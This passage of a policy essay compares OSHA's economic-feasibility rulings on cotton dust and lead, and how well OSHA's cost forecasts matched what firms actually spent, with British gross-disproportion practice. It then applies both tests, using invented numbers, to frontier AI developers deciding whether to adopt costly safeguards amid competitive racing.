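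The actual effect would probably be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's similar estimates.

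By contrast, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that AI companies could delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year if they spent no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. All these forecasts rest on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If the forecasts are even roughly right, a common rule would achieve little unless it restricted the research that matters most.

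OpenAI had already slowed some of its own work. In August 2026 it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to signs that its own next model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring needed about 20% more computing power. In September the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models. Its leaders later said this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but they gave no figure. The pause suggests that a developer will sometimes accept a disadvantage when a danger is close and visible, but it is poor evidence of how the same developer will act when the danger is distant or disputed.

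On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make that commitment.

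The proposal fits the view that competition is the problem, because a common limit would remove the advantage of ignoring it. But a company gives up very little by supporting a common limit until somebody enforces it, and the proposal does not show that OpenAI would stay below the limit if a rival refused to.

The companies would also have to agree on what to measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company calculates its score on its own private code, so the scores can't be compared. He also pointed out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same perplexity, although Anthropic's own capability index rates o1 much higher, at 142.5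 against 127 for GPT-4o. Later training accounts for the difference in capability, and a limit on perplexity alone would push companies to do more of it.

A common limit would be hard to apply for the same reason as a competitor clause: both require someone to know how capable a rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Kaplan suggested having evaluators work inside the companies, and Anthropic has begun to admit some. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposal names no outside body to check compliance.

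## Can a regulator tell what an industry can afford?

Before OSHA issues a standard, it has to forecast what the controls will cost an industry and whether the industry can pay, sometimes before anyone has built the controls. A British inspector has an easier task because they only have to estimate the cost of one measure at one site. If OSHA's forecasts are poor, the American test will ruin some industries that Congress wanted to keep and exempt others from controls they could easily have paid for.

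OSHA also gets much of its evidence from the firms it regulates. They know their own machines and accounts far better than OSHA does, and they have good reason to exaggerate the cost of complying.

### Two estimates for the cotton mills

OSHA had two estimates of what textile mills would spend on ventilation and other engineering controls. The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), which OSHA had hired, estimated $1.1 billion. Hovan Hocutt and Arthur Thomas, who worked for makers of dust control equipment, presented the industry's estimate of $543 million, about half as much.

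OSHA gave three reasons for rejecting RTI's figure, according to Justia's text of the Supreme Court ruling. RTI had included the cost of controls on every machine in the mills, even those that process only synthetic fibres and give off no cotton dust. RTI said that leaving these out could cut the cost by as much as 30%, from $1.1 billion to about $770 million. It had also used outdated data, and it had assumed that mills were only just meeting the old limit, although 28% of work areas at one large company, Burlington Industries, were already below 200 micrograms per cubic metre.

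Hocutt and Thomas used a survey of 353 mills that processed 80% of the country's cotton. OSHA thought their estimate of $543 million was also too high, partly because mills were already replacing old machines and would have fewer to refit. But they had costed looser limits than OSHA adopted. For spinning, they assumed 500 micrograms, and OSHA required 200. OSHA used their estimate anyway, in effect treating the overestimate and the underestimate as if they cancelled out. Its final figure of $656.5 million also included $75 million for processing seed, $31.5 million for processing waste, and $7 million for monitoring and medical checks.

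Justice Stewart dissented on this point alone. He was willing to accept that the industry had overstated the cost of a looser standard, but he didn't see how that made the industry's estimate reliable for a stricter one. He wrote that OSHA had not relied on "even a single estimate of the cost of the actual Standard".

OSHA blamed the industry for withholding better data. When questioned at a hearing, Hocutt said that practically all his information was confidential and added, "You can only take my word for the figures." He had also declined to estimate the cost of the stricter limits, because he thought mills could not reach them in spinning and weaving. The industry later handed over its survey with the number of machines deleted, and OSHA said it could not use the survey to correct the estimate without that number.

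Brennan's majority accepted the imperfect figure. The Act requires OSHA to use "the best available evidence", and OSHA could not use evidence the industry withheld. If judges had insisted on a precise estimate, any industry could have blocked a standard by withholding its data. Brennan agreed that an estimate for the actual standard would have been better, but the Supreme Court only had to decide whether the appeals court had grossly misapplied the rules on evidence.

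Stewart was right about the number. The better reason for upholding OSHA's finding was that RTI had also studied a much more expensive standard and thought the industry could afford it.

### Whether the mills could pay

OSHA had first proposed a limit of 200 micrograms for the whole cotton industry, including weaving. RTI estimated that this limit would cost $2.7 billion, more than four times OSHA's figure for the final standard, but still concluded that it would not seriously threaten the industry as a whole.

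RTI worked out how much each of six yarn-making operations would have to raise its prices to earn the same return as before. The increases ranged from 0.22 to 6.25 cents per dollar of sales. Yarn makers had been earning an average return of 4.1% on their investment. RTI calculated that without any price increases, one of the six operations would lose money and the other five would earn between 1.4% and 3.9%.

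The industry complained that RTI had assumed customers would pay the higher prices. RTI had started from the extreme assumption that they would buy just as much yarn as before, but it had tested how much this mattered. Its price figures would hold unless a 1% rise in price cut sales by substantially more than 1%. For 19 of the 25 cotton products it examined, a 1% rise would cut sales by 1% or less. RTI expected the higher prices to reduce consumption of cotton yarn by 1.68%.

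RTI based its confidence about imports on existing trade agreements, so its conclusion was partly a forecast of American trade policy, which neither OSHA nor the mills controlled.

Brennan reasoned that an industry able to bear $2.7 billion could certainly bear $656.5 million, even if that estimate was too low. The mills' lawyers helped his argument by treating $2.7 billion as the minimum cost and never explaining why $656.5 million would be too much. They did have a good point about timing. OSHA allowed four years for compliance, but RTI had assumed at least eight because equipment makers might not be able to supply every mill sooner. Brennan replied that mills unable to get the equipment in time could presumably obtain variances.

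The cotton record suggests that OSHA can sometimes judge feasibility without an accurate cost estimate. If an industry can afford an estimated cost that is almost certainly too high, the true cost matters much less. This does not work for an industry already close to the limit of what it can afford.

### Low, high and "best" estimates for lead

The lead standard affected more than 40 industries. For most, the capital cost was small, about $188 per exposed worker, and OSHA said it had received no evidence that they could not afford it. Five industries, including primary and secondary smelting, needed major changes.

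OSHA's consultant, DBA, made a low, a high and a "best" cost estimate for each of the five industries. For the low estimate, it took the lowest cost per worker and per ton at any plant it had studied and applied it to the whole industry. For the high estimate, it used the highest. The "best" estimate for the primary smelters was the sum of separate estimates for each plant. DBA had too little information to do this for the other four industries, so it used a geometric mean across the plants in its sample.

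The choice of average can greatly change the estimate. Suppose three sample plants would spend $5, $20 and $80 per ton, and their industry makes a million tons. The low estimate is $5 million and the high one is $80 million. The ordinary average gives $35 million. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of 5 × 20 × 80, gives only $20 million because it gives less weight to the expensive plant.

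OSHA argued that even DBA's "best" estimates were in fact high, because DBA had counted some costs twice. The D.C. Circuit's *United Steelworkers of America v. Marshall* (1981), Wright's lead ruling, describes OSHA's corrections. DBA had included equipment that smelters needed anyway under other rules, such as those on air pollution, and the money some firms would have to spend to meet the old limit of 200 micrograms, which they had never met. It also did not subtract tax relief or the value of more productive equipment.

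For the primary smelters, OSHA's corrected estimate was between $32 million and $47.2 million in 1976 prices. For the secondary smelters, DBA had estimated $51.1 million and an industry consultant $60.6 million, and OSHA reduced the estimate to $34.1 million.

These corrections make sense for working out what the new standard costs, but they are less useful for deciding what a smelter can afford. Suppose a smelter needs $3 million of equipment for the air pollution rules, $2 million to meet the old lead limit and another $5 million to meet the new one. The new standard costs $5 million, but the owner has to find $10 million. OSHA said it had allowed for these other costs when it considered the industries' general finances. A later review for Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), found that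 OSHA had not properly understood how heavy the combined burden would be for the secondary smelters. Masur and Posner's complaint that each new rule leaves an industry less able to afford the next one applies here.

OSHA was not neutral about costs either. Five days before the Secretary signed the lead standard, Eula Bingham, the head of OSHA, told a steelworkers' conference that it was "phony" to call safety rules inflationary. The judges thought the speech unwise but lawful.

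### Ten years for the primary smelters

All these corrected figures were for an interim limit of 100 micrograms, although the final limit was 50. OSHA did not estimate what the primary smelters would spend to get from 100 to 50, because nobody knew what technology they would use.

OSHA relied instead on what the smelters could charge. Meeting the interim limit would cost between 0.4 and 0.6 cents per pound of lead. OSHA thought the smelters could raise their price by a full cent, because battery makers and other customers would buy almost as much lead at the higher price. The rest of that cent would help cover the unknown cost of the final limit. OSHA also noted that ASARCO, a smelting company claiming to be in financial danger, had just committed nearly $90 million to environmental controls at two smelters. These would add 6.2 cents a pound, almost a third of the price of lead. OSHA took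 this as a sign that ASARCO expected to recover the money, but it could equally have meant that ASARCO had less left to spend on controlling lead dust.

The primary smelters had three years to reach the interim limit and ten to reach the final one. Wright thought the ten-year deadline was perhaps the most important reason for finding the standard feasible. One hope was a process that used wet chemistry instead of smelting and would release far less dust. It existed only in the laboratory, but OSHA had evidence that a pilot plant was possible within four years and that the industry could adopt the process within ten.

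A long deadline spreads the cost of compliance and gives engineers time to develop new technology, but it also makes feasibility harder to forecast. For its lead standard, OSHA had to predict lead prices and technology a decade ahead.

### Where OSHA lost

In 1979, the appeals court sent the cottonseed oil part of the cotton dust standard back to OSHA because it could not tell how the agency had concluded that the standard was feasible for that industry. The court asked for a better explanation but did not find the standard infeasible.

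Wright's court did the same for several industries covered by the lead standard. Six of them were still contesting OSHA's findings more than 12 years after the agency issued the standard, according to the D.C. Circuit (1991).

In 1989 OSHA tried to work faster by setting limits for 428 toxic substances in a single rule. Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, challenged it. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down all 428 limits, and the older ones came back into force. OSHA had sorted firms into broad sectors and described the kinds of controls that might generally work in each. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, this was not enough to create a presumption that firms could comply. For some substances, OSHA had not analysed every sector affected. The judges also objected to its use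 of average costs, which can be misleading about individual industries.

An average can hide a high cost to one industry. Suppose a sector contains ten industries of equal size. Nine would spend 0.1% of their revenue on a new limit, and the tenth would spend 8%. The average of 0.89% looks harmless, but the tenth industry may not survive.

OSHA had a similar problem with its 1992 standard for cadmium, a toxic metal used in some pigments. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Color Pigments Mfrs. Ass'n v. OSHA* describes a challenge to the standard on behalf of dry colour formulators, a small trade that uses these pigments. The formulators could not easily pass their costs on to customers, and the market for cadmium-based colours had shrunk by 35%. The court told OSHA to examine that industry specifically.

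In these cases, judges objected when OSHA had hardly studied an industry or could not explain its conclusion. They did not object to rough forecasts as such, and had accepted a very rough one for the cotton mills, whose finances RTI had studied in detail. This scrutiny protects small industries from being overlooked, but it also limits how many hazards OSHA can deal with, because an agency that needs years to study the industries affected by one substance cannot do the same for 428.

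### The 1% and 10% screen

OSHA now usually starts by comparing the yearly cost of a proposed standard with each industry's revenue and profits. As a rule of thumb, it assumes that the standard will not threaten an industry if the cost is below 1% of revenue and 10% of profit. If the cost exceeds either threshold, OSHA looks more closely. Neither percentage comes from the Act or from Wright's test.

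The drug makers in the earlier solvent example would pass easily. Ventilation and enclosure together would cost them $45 million a year, or 0.45% of their revenue and 4.5% of profit. The furniture strippers would fail even with ventilation alone, which would cost them 5% of revenue and 125% of profit. The electroplaters would also have failed at the stricter chromium limit, which would have cost them 2.7% of revenue and 65% of profit.

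But an industry can fail the screen and still be able to pay. The interim lead limit would have cost the primary smelters roughly 2% to 3% of the price of their lead, which is above the revenue threshold, but OSHA found the limit feasible because the smelters could raise their prices. The screen measures only the size of the cost, and for both cotton and lead the ability to raise prices mattered at least as much.

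OSHA used the screen for its 2016 standard on silica, a dust that comes from cutting stone and concrete and causes lung disease. It estimated that the standard would cost the covered industries about $1 billion a year in total. Industry groups challenged the standard, partly on economic grounds, and the D.C. Circuit rejected all their objections in 2017. OSHA used the screen again in 2024 for its proposed standard on heat at work.

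The screen avoids some of the trouble OSHA had in 1992 because OSHA applies it to fairly narrow industries, but it still relies on averages within each one. Suppose 100 equal firms together earn $50 million on sales of $1 billion, and a standard costs them $4 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue and 8% of profit, so the industry passes. If ten firms with old buildings pay $3 million of the total, each loses 60% of its profit. Under Wright's test, the standard is still feasible if the ten are merely marginal firms. Calling it feasible would be a serious mistake if they were really a separate trade, like the dry colour formulators.

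### Forecasts compared with what firms spent

The Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts for eight standards with the actual results. It found useful cost figures for five of the health standards, and in each case looked only at the industries most affected.

| Standard and industry | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974: plastics makers | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
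| Cotton dust, 1978: textile mills | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead, 1978: secondary smelters | $150 million in capital | No more than $20 million by early 1994 |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: metal foundries | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. OSHA cut the limit on workers' exposure from 500 parts per million to one, although the industry and OSHA's own consultant said this was infeasible. The consultant forecast a cost of $1 billion, and OSHA published no forecast of its own. OSHA allowed up to seven years for compliance, but the firms needed only about 18 months. Within a year, one firm was selling a new process that made the plastic more efficiently and exposed workers to less of the gas.

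The cotton mills spent less than a third of what OSHA had predicted. (Both figures in the table are yearly costs in 1982 prices, so they are not comparable with the earlier total of $656.5 million.) Foreign competition was pushing the mills to modernise, and the new machines were faster, needed fewer workers and gave off less dust. Part of the saving comes from how costs are assigned, because if a mill buys a new machine mainly to keep up with foreign producers, little of the price counts as a cost of dust control. The Office of Technology Assessment also reports that serious respiratory disease fell from 20% of the workforce to about 1%.

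OSHA had expected some of this modernisation, but it based its finding mainly on refitting old machines. This made sense as preparation for a lawsuit, because OSHA needs only one affordable way of complying to prove feasibility, and judges are more likely to accept a finding based on equipment that already exists. Firms then look for cheaper ways to comply. Most foundries, for example, switched to resins containing less formaldehyde, although OSHA had assumed that they would install ventilation and enclosures.

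OSHA underestimated some costs. The foundries that did improve their ventilation paid considerably more than it had predicted. Hospitals also spent more than predicted on controlling exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas for sterilising equipment, partly because many of them cut exposure well below the legal limit out of concern about long-term health risks and future lawsuits.

The figure for lead is misleading, because the secondary smelters spent so little mainly by not complying. In 1994, airborne lead in most of their plants still exceeded the old limit of 200 micrograms, and the new limit was 50. They relied heavily on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities. Their workers' blood lead levels fell appreciably, helped by a general decline in lead in the environment. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that many more smelters would probably have closed if they had spent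 what OSHA predicted.

OSHA's record looks better if judged only on whether an industry could comply. It was right about technology in seven of the eight cases and about economics in six, with lead unclear on both counts. It was wrong about the economics of a 1988 rule that allowed factories to use electronic sensors to start power presses. OSHA predicted productivity gains of about $182 million a year, but the rule required an independent body to certify each system. No organisation would take on the risk of being sued, so hardly any factory adopted the sensors. OSHA's analysis was already about four years old when it issued the rule.

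Eight standards are a small sample. The researchers chose mostly expensive and controversial ones, so the results probably don't exaggerate how well industries coped. The sample also includes only standards that OSHA issued. If OSHA wrongly decides that an industry cannot afford a stricter limit, the industry doesn't pay for the controls, so nobody finds out what they would have cost.

Ethylene oxide shows how such a mistake can happen. NIOSH had recommended a limit of 0.1 parts per million. OSHA chose one part per million because available instruments could not reliably measure much lower levels, and it admitted that this limit left a significant risk. Better instruments appeared within about three years.

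OSHA may also have overestimated what the stricter chromium limit would cost electroplaters. If its estimate was as far off as the one for cotton mills, the limit would have cost them about 0.8% of revenue and 19% of profit. They would have passed the screen's revenue test but failed its profit test, and OSHA's case for the looser limit would have been much weaker. Nobody knows whether the estimate was that far off. Still, the available evidence suggests that when OSHA studies an industry properly, it is more likely to overestimate the cost of compliance than to ruin the industry.

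### What became of the mills and smelters

Most of the American cotton textile industry has since disappeared, but the timing makes OSHA an unlikely cause. In the late 1990s, American mills used about twice as much cotton as they had in 1980, soon after OSHA issued its standard. The industry collapsed later, as trade barriers fell. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the last import quotas under the old textile agreements ended in 2005.

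RTI was right that trade agreements protected the mills, but the agreements did not last. Dust control can have played only a small part in the mills' decline. RTI had estimated that a stricter standard than the one OSHA adopted would cost yarn makers 1.9 cents per dollar of sales each year, and the mills ended up spending much less than OSHA expected. Foreign producers' wage advantage was far larger. The standard may have hastened the closure of some old mills that could not afford new machines. Many textile workers also lost their jobs while output was still growing, because the new machines needed fewer people. Mills probably bought the machines mainly to compete, although the dust limit gave them another reason.

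The United States no longer has any primary lead smelters. Bunker Hill, one of the four companies in the lead case, closed its Idaho smelter in the early 1980s. The last one in the country, at Herculaneum, Missouri, closed at the end of 2013. Its owner, Doe Run, blamed the EPA's tighter limit on lead in outdoor air, which is separate from OSHA's limit for workers. In 1978, OSHA had hoped that companies would build plants that used wet chemistry. Doe Run considered building one but decided against it.

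OSHA had also been wrong about the price of lead. It expected growing world demand to strengthen the smelters, but the inflation-adjusted price fell sharply after 1979 and did not recover until the late 1980s. Many small secondary smelters closed while facing low prices, the EPA's rules on emissions and future clean-up costs, and OSHA's standard. The standard probably contributed only modestly to the closures, since the industry had spent so little on the controls it required. The recyclers that survived were more productive, and companies were opening new recycling plants by the mid-1980s.

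Wright had described formal ways for firms to get relief when a forecast proved wrong, but the secondary smelters got much of their relief informally. OSHA's inspectors pressed for improvements case by case and apparently tolerated plants that had not installed all the required controls. This probably kept some smelters open, but it left workers depending on respirators long after the five-year deadline for engineering controls.

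## What each test would require of competing AI developers

Applying the American or British test to a frontier developer's models is an analogy, because neither test governs AI models as such. OSHA limits what employees breathe at work, and British regulators developed their test for mines, factories and nuclear sites. An example with invented numbers shows where the analogy works and where it fails.

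Suppose four developers each have annual revenue of $20 billion, and each one's models could cause an accident that kills 100,000 people. If a regulator values each death avoided at $3 million, the accident would do $300 billion of harm. Developers' own policies can be much vaguer. One developer promises not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but does not define the term, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

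### Two invented safeguards

Safeguard A costs each developer $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance that its models cause the accident by one in a million. Safeguard B costs $3 billion a year and lowers that chance by one in 200.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to each developer | $100 million | $3 billion |
| Share of revenue | 0.5% | 15% |
| Yearly benefit | $0.3 million | $1.5 billion |
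| Cost divided by benefit | 333 | 2 |
| Economic feasibility | Feasible | Depends on prices |
| Gross disproportion | Not required | Probably required |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Not required | Not required |

A is affordable but prevents almost nothing. Its benefit is $300 billion divided by a million, or $0.3 million a year. A British developer could refuse A because it costs 333 times its benefit, and the highest factor John Locke suggested for gross disproportion was about ten. A is economically feasible under the American test because its cost as a share of revenue is only half the level at which OSHA usually looks more closely.

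OSHA still could not require A just because developers can afford it. It must first find a significant risk. If any of 340 million Americans could be a victim of the accident, A lowers each person's yearly chance of dying by about one in 3.4 billion. Stevens thought that even a larger chance, one in a billion, was clearly insignificant.

The same requirement could block B, which would be a much worse result. If all four developers adopted B, they would prevent an average of 2,000 deaths a year, but each American's yearly risk would fall by only about one in 170,000. Stevens gave one in a thousand as an example of a significant risk, though only as an illustration. A regulator applying the requirement to AI would have to consider the size of the accident as well as the risk to each person.

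If B gets past that stage, its economic feasibility depends on what customers will pay. Suppose each developer has costs of $17 billion a year and a profit of $3 billion. All four adopt B and raise their prices by 10%. If sales fall by 5%, each developer's revenue rises to $20.9 billion, and after paying for B it still makes $0.9 billion. If sales fall by 10%, revenue drops to $19.8 billion and each developer loses $0.2 billion a year. (For simplicity, their other costs stay the same.)

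A standard that causes permanent losses throughout an industry threatens the industry's existence. The outcome with a $0.9 billion profit is harder to judge, because the developers survive but their margin falls from 15% to about 4%. In the cotton dust case, the Supreme Court left open whether OSHA may reduce an industry's profitability in this way.

A British regulator would probably require B. It costs twice its benefit, which is about the most Locke would have asked for when the risk to the public is low. A yearly chance of at least one in 200 of killing 100,000 people is not low. If the factor were ten, a developer would have to spend up to ten times the benefit, or $15 billion. ONR divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and expects urgent action on unacceptable risks. It would surely class this risk as unacceptable at a nuclear site, and would not let the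 site's owner use a cost-benefit analysis to justify leaving the risk that high.

Some of these results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the regulator valued each death at $10 million, B's benefit would be $5 billion, and B would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test. A would still cost 100 times its benefit. The assumed probabilities affect the results more. With a factor of ten and $3 million per death, a British developer would have to adopt A if it lowered the chance of an accident by one in 30,000, and could refuse B if it lowered the chance by less than one in 1,000.

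The contrast between the tests does not depend on these figures. Economic feasibility can rule out an expensive safeguard that saves many lives, even though it does not rule out a cheap one that achieves very little.

### One developer acts alone

Suppose only one developer adopts B. If it keeps its prices unchanged, B eliminates its profit. If it raises them by 10%, it might lose 30% of its customers to three cheaper rivals.

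| | Revenue | Costs, including B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts B | $20 billion | $17 billion | $3 billion |
| All four adopt B and raise prices by 10% | $20.9 billion | $20 billion | $0.9 billion |
| One adopts B and keeps its prices | $20 billion | $20 billion | Zero |
| One adopts B and raises prices by 10% | $15.4 billion | $20 billion | –$4.6 billion |

A developer that acts alone cannot pass on the cost of B. As with the cotton mills, this is weak evidence that the four developers could not pass it on if they all acted together.

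B also benefits the developer, because a large enough accident might destroy the company. In October 2026 investors expected Anthropic to be worth between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). The lower figure is about 22 times its annualised revenue then. At that ratio, each invented developer would be worth about $440 billion, and lowering its yearly chance of destruction by 0.5 percentage points would be worth $2.2 billion. That is less than the $3 billion cost, so a developer that considered only its own survival would not adopt B.

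If an accident at any of the four developers would destroy all of them, a rule binding all four would lower each one's yearly chance of destruction by four in 200. That reduction is worth $8.8 billion to each developer, more than the $3 billion each would still pay. The rule could therefore be in every developer's interest even though none of them would adopt B alone.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the same problem in more detail. Three companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and a company that gets ahead has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the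 chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that best serves the companies' joint interest, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Gan attributes about 65% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each company bearing only part of the danger it creates.

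These figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies choose to race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for about 44% of the gap.

A developer might still claim that its rivals will keep advancing regardless of what it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that whether rivals do so depends on the level of danger. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed rate. Once the leading model gets too far ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both companies' profits. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and the leader pauses until safety research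 or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

The hypothetical developers would behave similarly. If B cut the chance of an accident by one in 100 instead of one in 200, it would be worth $4.4 billion to a developer acting alone, more than its cost. A developer that believes the danger is this great cannot easily argue that its rivals have no reason to adopt B, unless it thinks they underestimate the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can temporarily hide their newest models, because a company can then build a lead before its rival responds.

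Under the American test, the developer's complaint about its rivals is a good reason to write a common standard. Until OSHA writes one, section 6(b)(5) does not require any developer to adopt B, so none needs an excuse for not adopting it. Once a standard exists, a rival's failure to comply is a matter for enforcement and does not excuse other developers.

A developer that waited for the standard might still be liable for negligence under ordinary American law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats did not carry one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Liability for omitting B is less clear, since B costs more than its expected benefit.

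In Britain the developer would already owe the duty, so it would need a stronger argument, and it could argue that sales lost to rivals add to the cost of B. Whether such losses count is unsettled. If they do, and they come to $2 billion a year, the sacrifice rises to $5 billion, which is 3.3 times the benefit. The developer could then refuse B if the factor were two or three, but not if it were ten.

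The developer could also argue that B achieves less while rivals go without it. This argument fails for an accident caused by the developer's own model, because B lowers the chance of that accident by one in 200 whatever rivals do. The argument is more plausible for misuse. If four out of five attackers would switch to another company's model, B prevents only a fifth as much harm. Its benefit is then $0.3 billion, and its cost is $3 billion.

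British law might not let the developer make that deduction. ONR tells each site to consider only the risks and sacrifices within its own undertaking. If the same rule applied here, the developer would have to count the full reduction in risk from its own models, even if some of that risk moved elsewhere. It also couldn't count the claimed safety benefit of having a careful company in the lead. However, ONR may consider risks at other sites when it decides how to enforce the law. A regulator could therefore find that the developer had broken its duty but deal with its rivals first.

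### When one firm is a quarter of the industry

Wright could accept the closure of some small recycling smelters because dozens of others would remain. If one of four AI developers closed, the average market share of the remaining three would rise from 25% to 33%. A regulator would probably have to consider whether three developers are enough before calling the failed company marginal.

The closest precedent is primary lead smelting, which had four companies but faced competition from recycled and imported lead. With so few companies, OSHA could study each one's finances. According to the D.C. Circuit, the estimated costs equaled about 2% of the industry's 1976 profits if the companies could not pass any of them on. For individual companies, the share ranged from 1.7% to 15.9%.

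OSHA concluded that all four could remain profitable, so Wright did not have to decide what should happen if one of them could not. B could easily raise that question. Suppose three of the AI developers can pay for B, but the fourth has less money and would close. The regulator could let it close, give it more time, or weaken the standard for everyone. Under Wright's test, the fourth developer might also resist enforcement by proving that its closure would wreck the industry's competitive structure.

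The last two options could reward the wrong company. The fourth developer may be short of money because it spent heavily on a failed model, or because it neglected safety while the others were already paying for parts of B. McGowan would have let such a company fail in an industry of 100 firms, but its size might save it in an industry of four. The other three would then have reason to doubt that they should comply early.

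A supporter of the American test could reply that a company can fail without its models disappearing. A new owner could buy the models, the computers and the company's name, and keep most of the staff. Competition would suffer much less if the buyer came from outside the industry than if it was one of the three survivors. The regulator would need to investigate the likely buyers before accepting that the company was too important to lose.

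Other suppliers could also preserve competition, as imported and recycled lead did. But imported lead did not put dust into the air of American smelters, whereas a model from a developer outside the standard could cause the accident that B is meant to prevent. When customers can switch more easily to models without B, losing one developer harms competition less, but B may also achieve less.

It is also unclear whether a regulator should want to keep four developers. In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on the number of companies. If each company adds its own danger, each may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. Preserving the number of AI developers might therefore conflict with safety. Preserving the number of cotton mills did not conflict with protecting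 their workers, because mills did not become dustier when there were more of them.

But Gan's model leaves out customers, who would probably pay more if there were fewer suppliers. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. An expensive standard could have that effect even if all four developers survived, because a new company would need $3 billion a year for B before it could compete. Protecting the competitive structure has some value here, but it should not outweigh a large reduction in the chance of 100,000 deaths.

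A British regulator would not have to decide how many developers the country needs. The small number of firms would matter mainly because it leaves little established good practice to follow. ONR says good practice is less helpful in novel situations and is usually only a starting point for a more detailed argument.

The first developer to adopt B could make it harder for the other three to refuse. One company's methods are not yet established practice, but an inspector could point to a working example and ask the others why they had not done the same. They could no longer say that nobody knew how to do it, and their rival's experience would show B's actual cost.

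### Developers that lose money

OSHA usually screens costs against revenue and profit, which works poorly for developers that make no profit. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Safeguard A would cost it $25 million a quarter, or 0.25% of revenue, well below the 1% threshold. But because OpenAI has no profit, a safeguard of any cost would fail the profit half of the screen.

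Anthropic's result would depend on the quarter and the definition of profit. It had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A would have taken 2.6% of the second-quarter profit and failed the profit screen in the third quarter. Yet Anthropic's revenue had risen from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, so A had become easier to afford.

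Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing power. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. Without those charges and the cost of paying staff in shares, it had a margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion, and A would have cost only 1% of that. A regulator who used the wrong definition of profit could therefore reject a safeguard because of a company's charitable donations.

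B would also look more affordable for these companies than for the invented ones. It would cost $750 million a quarter, which is 4.4% of Anthropic's revenue and 7.5% of OpenAI's. For OpenAI, it would add about 7% to a loss that investors were already willing to cover. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to pay for B for almost 49 years. But it had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so much of the $146.6 billion already had a use.

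These commitments put the developers in a different position from a poor furniture stripper. The furniture stripper earns little from its existing business, while an AI developer may lose money because it is spending on a larger future business. If the developer has to pay for B, it can buy fewer chips and grow more slowly. This would hurt the company, but it would not threaten its existence unless it needs the extra growth to survive.

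The developers could reply that they do need it, because investors are paying for the chance to lead the industry and would stop if growth slowed. This is a serious argument against imposing the costs on only one developer. A common rule would slow all of them, so no developer would lose its place to another just by complying. Investors might still put less money into the industry as a whole, and a regulator would have to estimate how much less.

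Recent price cuts make it harder to tell whether customers would pay for B. Dina says that aggressive price cuts helped raise OpenAI's revenue. Nolan says that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. A developer in this position would struggle to raise its prices alone. But $600 million is 80% of B's quarterly cost, so under a common rule developers might cover much of that cost by cutting prices more slowly, without charging any customer more than before.

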